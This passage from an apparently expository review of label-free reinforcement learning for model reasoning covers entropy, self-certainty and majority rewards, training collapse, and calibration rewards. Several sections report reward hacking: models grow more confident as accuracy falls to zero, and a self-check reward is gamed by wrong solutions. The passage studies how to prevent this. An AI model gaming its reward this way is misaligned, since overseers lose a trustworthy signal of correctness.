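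Zhang and colleagues suggest that training first removes needless hesitation and then useful checking. In Qwen3-1.7B, words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" fell from 5.4% of the text to 3.4% over 80 updates. On one polynomial division problem, the untrained model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking until it reached the length limit. After 80 updates with an entropy reward, the model wrote down the right coefficients, added them incorrectly to get −5x + 3, and stopped.

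These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same Qwen2.5-3B model on the same problems and found that accuracy stayed near its peak for two passes through the data. The two groups used different software and may have used different learning rates, so the length of training alone doesn't determine when the decline begins.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found much worse declines with self-certainty. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. In one response from the end of training, the model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but always left out 142, although it had earlier calculated 284 / 2 = 142.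 Its self-certainty for this problem was 101.6, up from 93.7 at the most accurate point in training, so a selector using self-certainty would have preferred the later, wrong response.

Other rewards fail in different ways. He et al. compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole chain produced very short answers, because that score favors short chains. The two rewards that average over tokens, entropy and log-probability, produced repetition. Performance declined most slowly when the reward was self-certainty or agreement with the majority answer. Nearly every setting of the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of chains eventually led to a decline. With the majority reward, even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, whereas training on correct answers did not show this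 pattern.

Sampling more chains per question made the majority label more reliable but also made training collapse sooner. Training collapsed within 180 updates with 32 chains and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data.

### What determines how long the gains last

The result depends heavily on the starting model, but researchers disagree about which property matters most. Zhang and colleagues think it is high initial entropy. They averaged the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, and found that blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved while one with 20% hardly did. A study of the majority reward by He and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but collapsed by update 200, while the DeepSeek model remained stable. Both findings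 may hold, because a high-entropy model can have more formatting errors to fix at first and still be right less often when it is confident.

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. Over 600 updates with the majority reward, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other benchmarks even when nearly every majority answer was wrong. He et al. suggest that the model memorizes answers to a small set without changing its general behavior much. TTRL on a short list of test questions is therefore safer than long training on a large collection.

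Lu and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts each chain's token scores from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows. One chain beats another only if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, so a few extremely confident tokens aren't enough for a chain to win. A chain earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The method also leaves out short chains and skips questions on which all the rewards are equal.

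The table shows average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The SIF figures come from the end of training, while those for the other trained models come from the versions that scored best on a validation set.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority answer | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
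| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF avoided most of the decline and beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models. Confidence can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key does, so this lead probably comes from something else, such as the preference for longer chains. The older methods also have a practical problem, because stopping them at their peak requires labeled validation questions, which means the training is no longer entirely label-free.

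A reward based on checking answers stayed useful for longer than one based on token probabilities. He and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model solved each puzzle and then judged its own solution, and that judgment was the reward. Around update 200 the judgments became less accurate because the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but they later recovered, and the model's actual accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so the result may not extend to problems where a model can't check its work reliably.

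### Training confidence to be truthful

Training can instead use correct answers to teach a model when to be confident. Wu and colleagues, whose example of a calibrated but uninformative model appeared earlier, ask Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state a confidence p with each answer. One of their rewards is

R = v − (p − v)²,

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average and 0.9 earns −0.27. Overconfidence therefore costs the model reward, unlike with RENT or Intuitor.

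This reward also favors a model that can tell right chains from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't require. If a model makes one right and one wrong guess at a question and gives both a confidence of 0.5, its average reward is 0.25. If it gives the right guess a confidence of 1 and the wrong one 0, the average is 0.5. The model can learn to make this distinction only if something in its chains indicates which guess is more likely to be right.

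Wu and colleagues first tried stating in the prompt how confident the model had to be before answering. This failed because the model refused about equally often whatever confidence the prompt required. Training the model to state its own confidence worked better, and they report that using the resulting estimates to choose among sampled answers outperformed majority voting.

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards using stated confidence ratings from 1 to 10. Its own method, C3RL, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the model rates a correct answer above 5 or a wrong answer at 5 or below. C3RL also accounts for how often the original model solved each question. The table averages three text benchmarks.

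| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, correctness only | 65.3% | 0.550 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, calibration only | 56.6% | 0.761 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, C3RL | 64.5% | 0.696 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, correctness only | 48.9% | 0.549 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, calibration only | 23.3% | 0.667 | 0.081 |
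| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, C3RL | 50.1% | 0.691 | 0.159 |

Rewarding only correctness left the ratings barely better than chance. Llama's accuracy fell from 43.9% before training to 23.3% when only calibration was rewarded, because a wrong answer with a low rating counts as perfectly calibrated. C3RL kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training while making the ratings much more informative. However, its bonus is the same for a rating of 6 as for a 10, so it does little to train the model to rank two chains that are both probably right.

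Yang and colleagues then used the ratings to decide when to stop sampling. Their program divides each rating by 10 and adds up the results for every answer. If the leading answer has a total of c₁ and the runner-up has c₂, the estimated chance that the leader deserves its lead is

∫ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx from 0 to 0.5, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

Two matching answers rated 9 give a chance of 0.86, while two rated 3 give 0.67, so the program is more likely to draw another chain in the second case. When it stops, it returns the answer with the highest total.

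This procedure was more accurate than a majority vote and used up to 12.33 times less computation. At least part of that saving comes from stopping early, which a program can also do when unweighted answers agree. The evidence for better selection comes mainly from weighted votes, because the AUROCs in the table pool answers to different questions.
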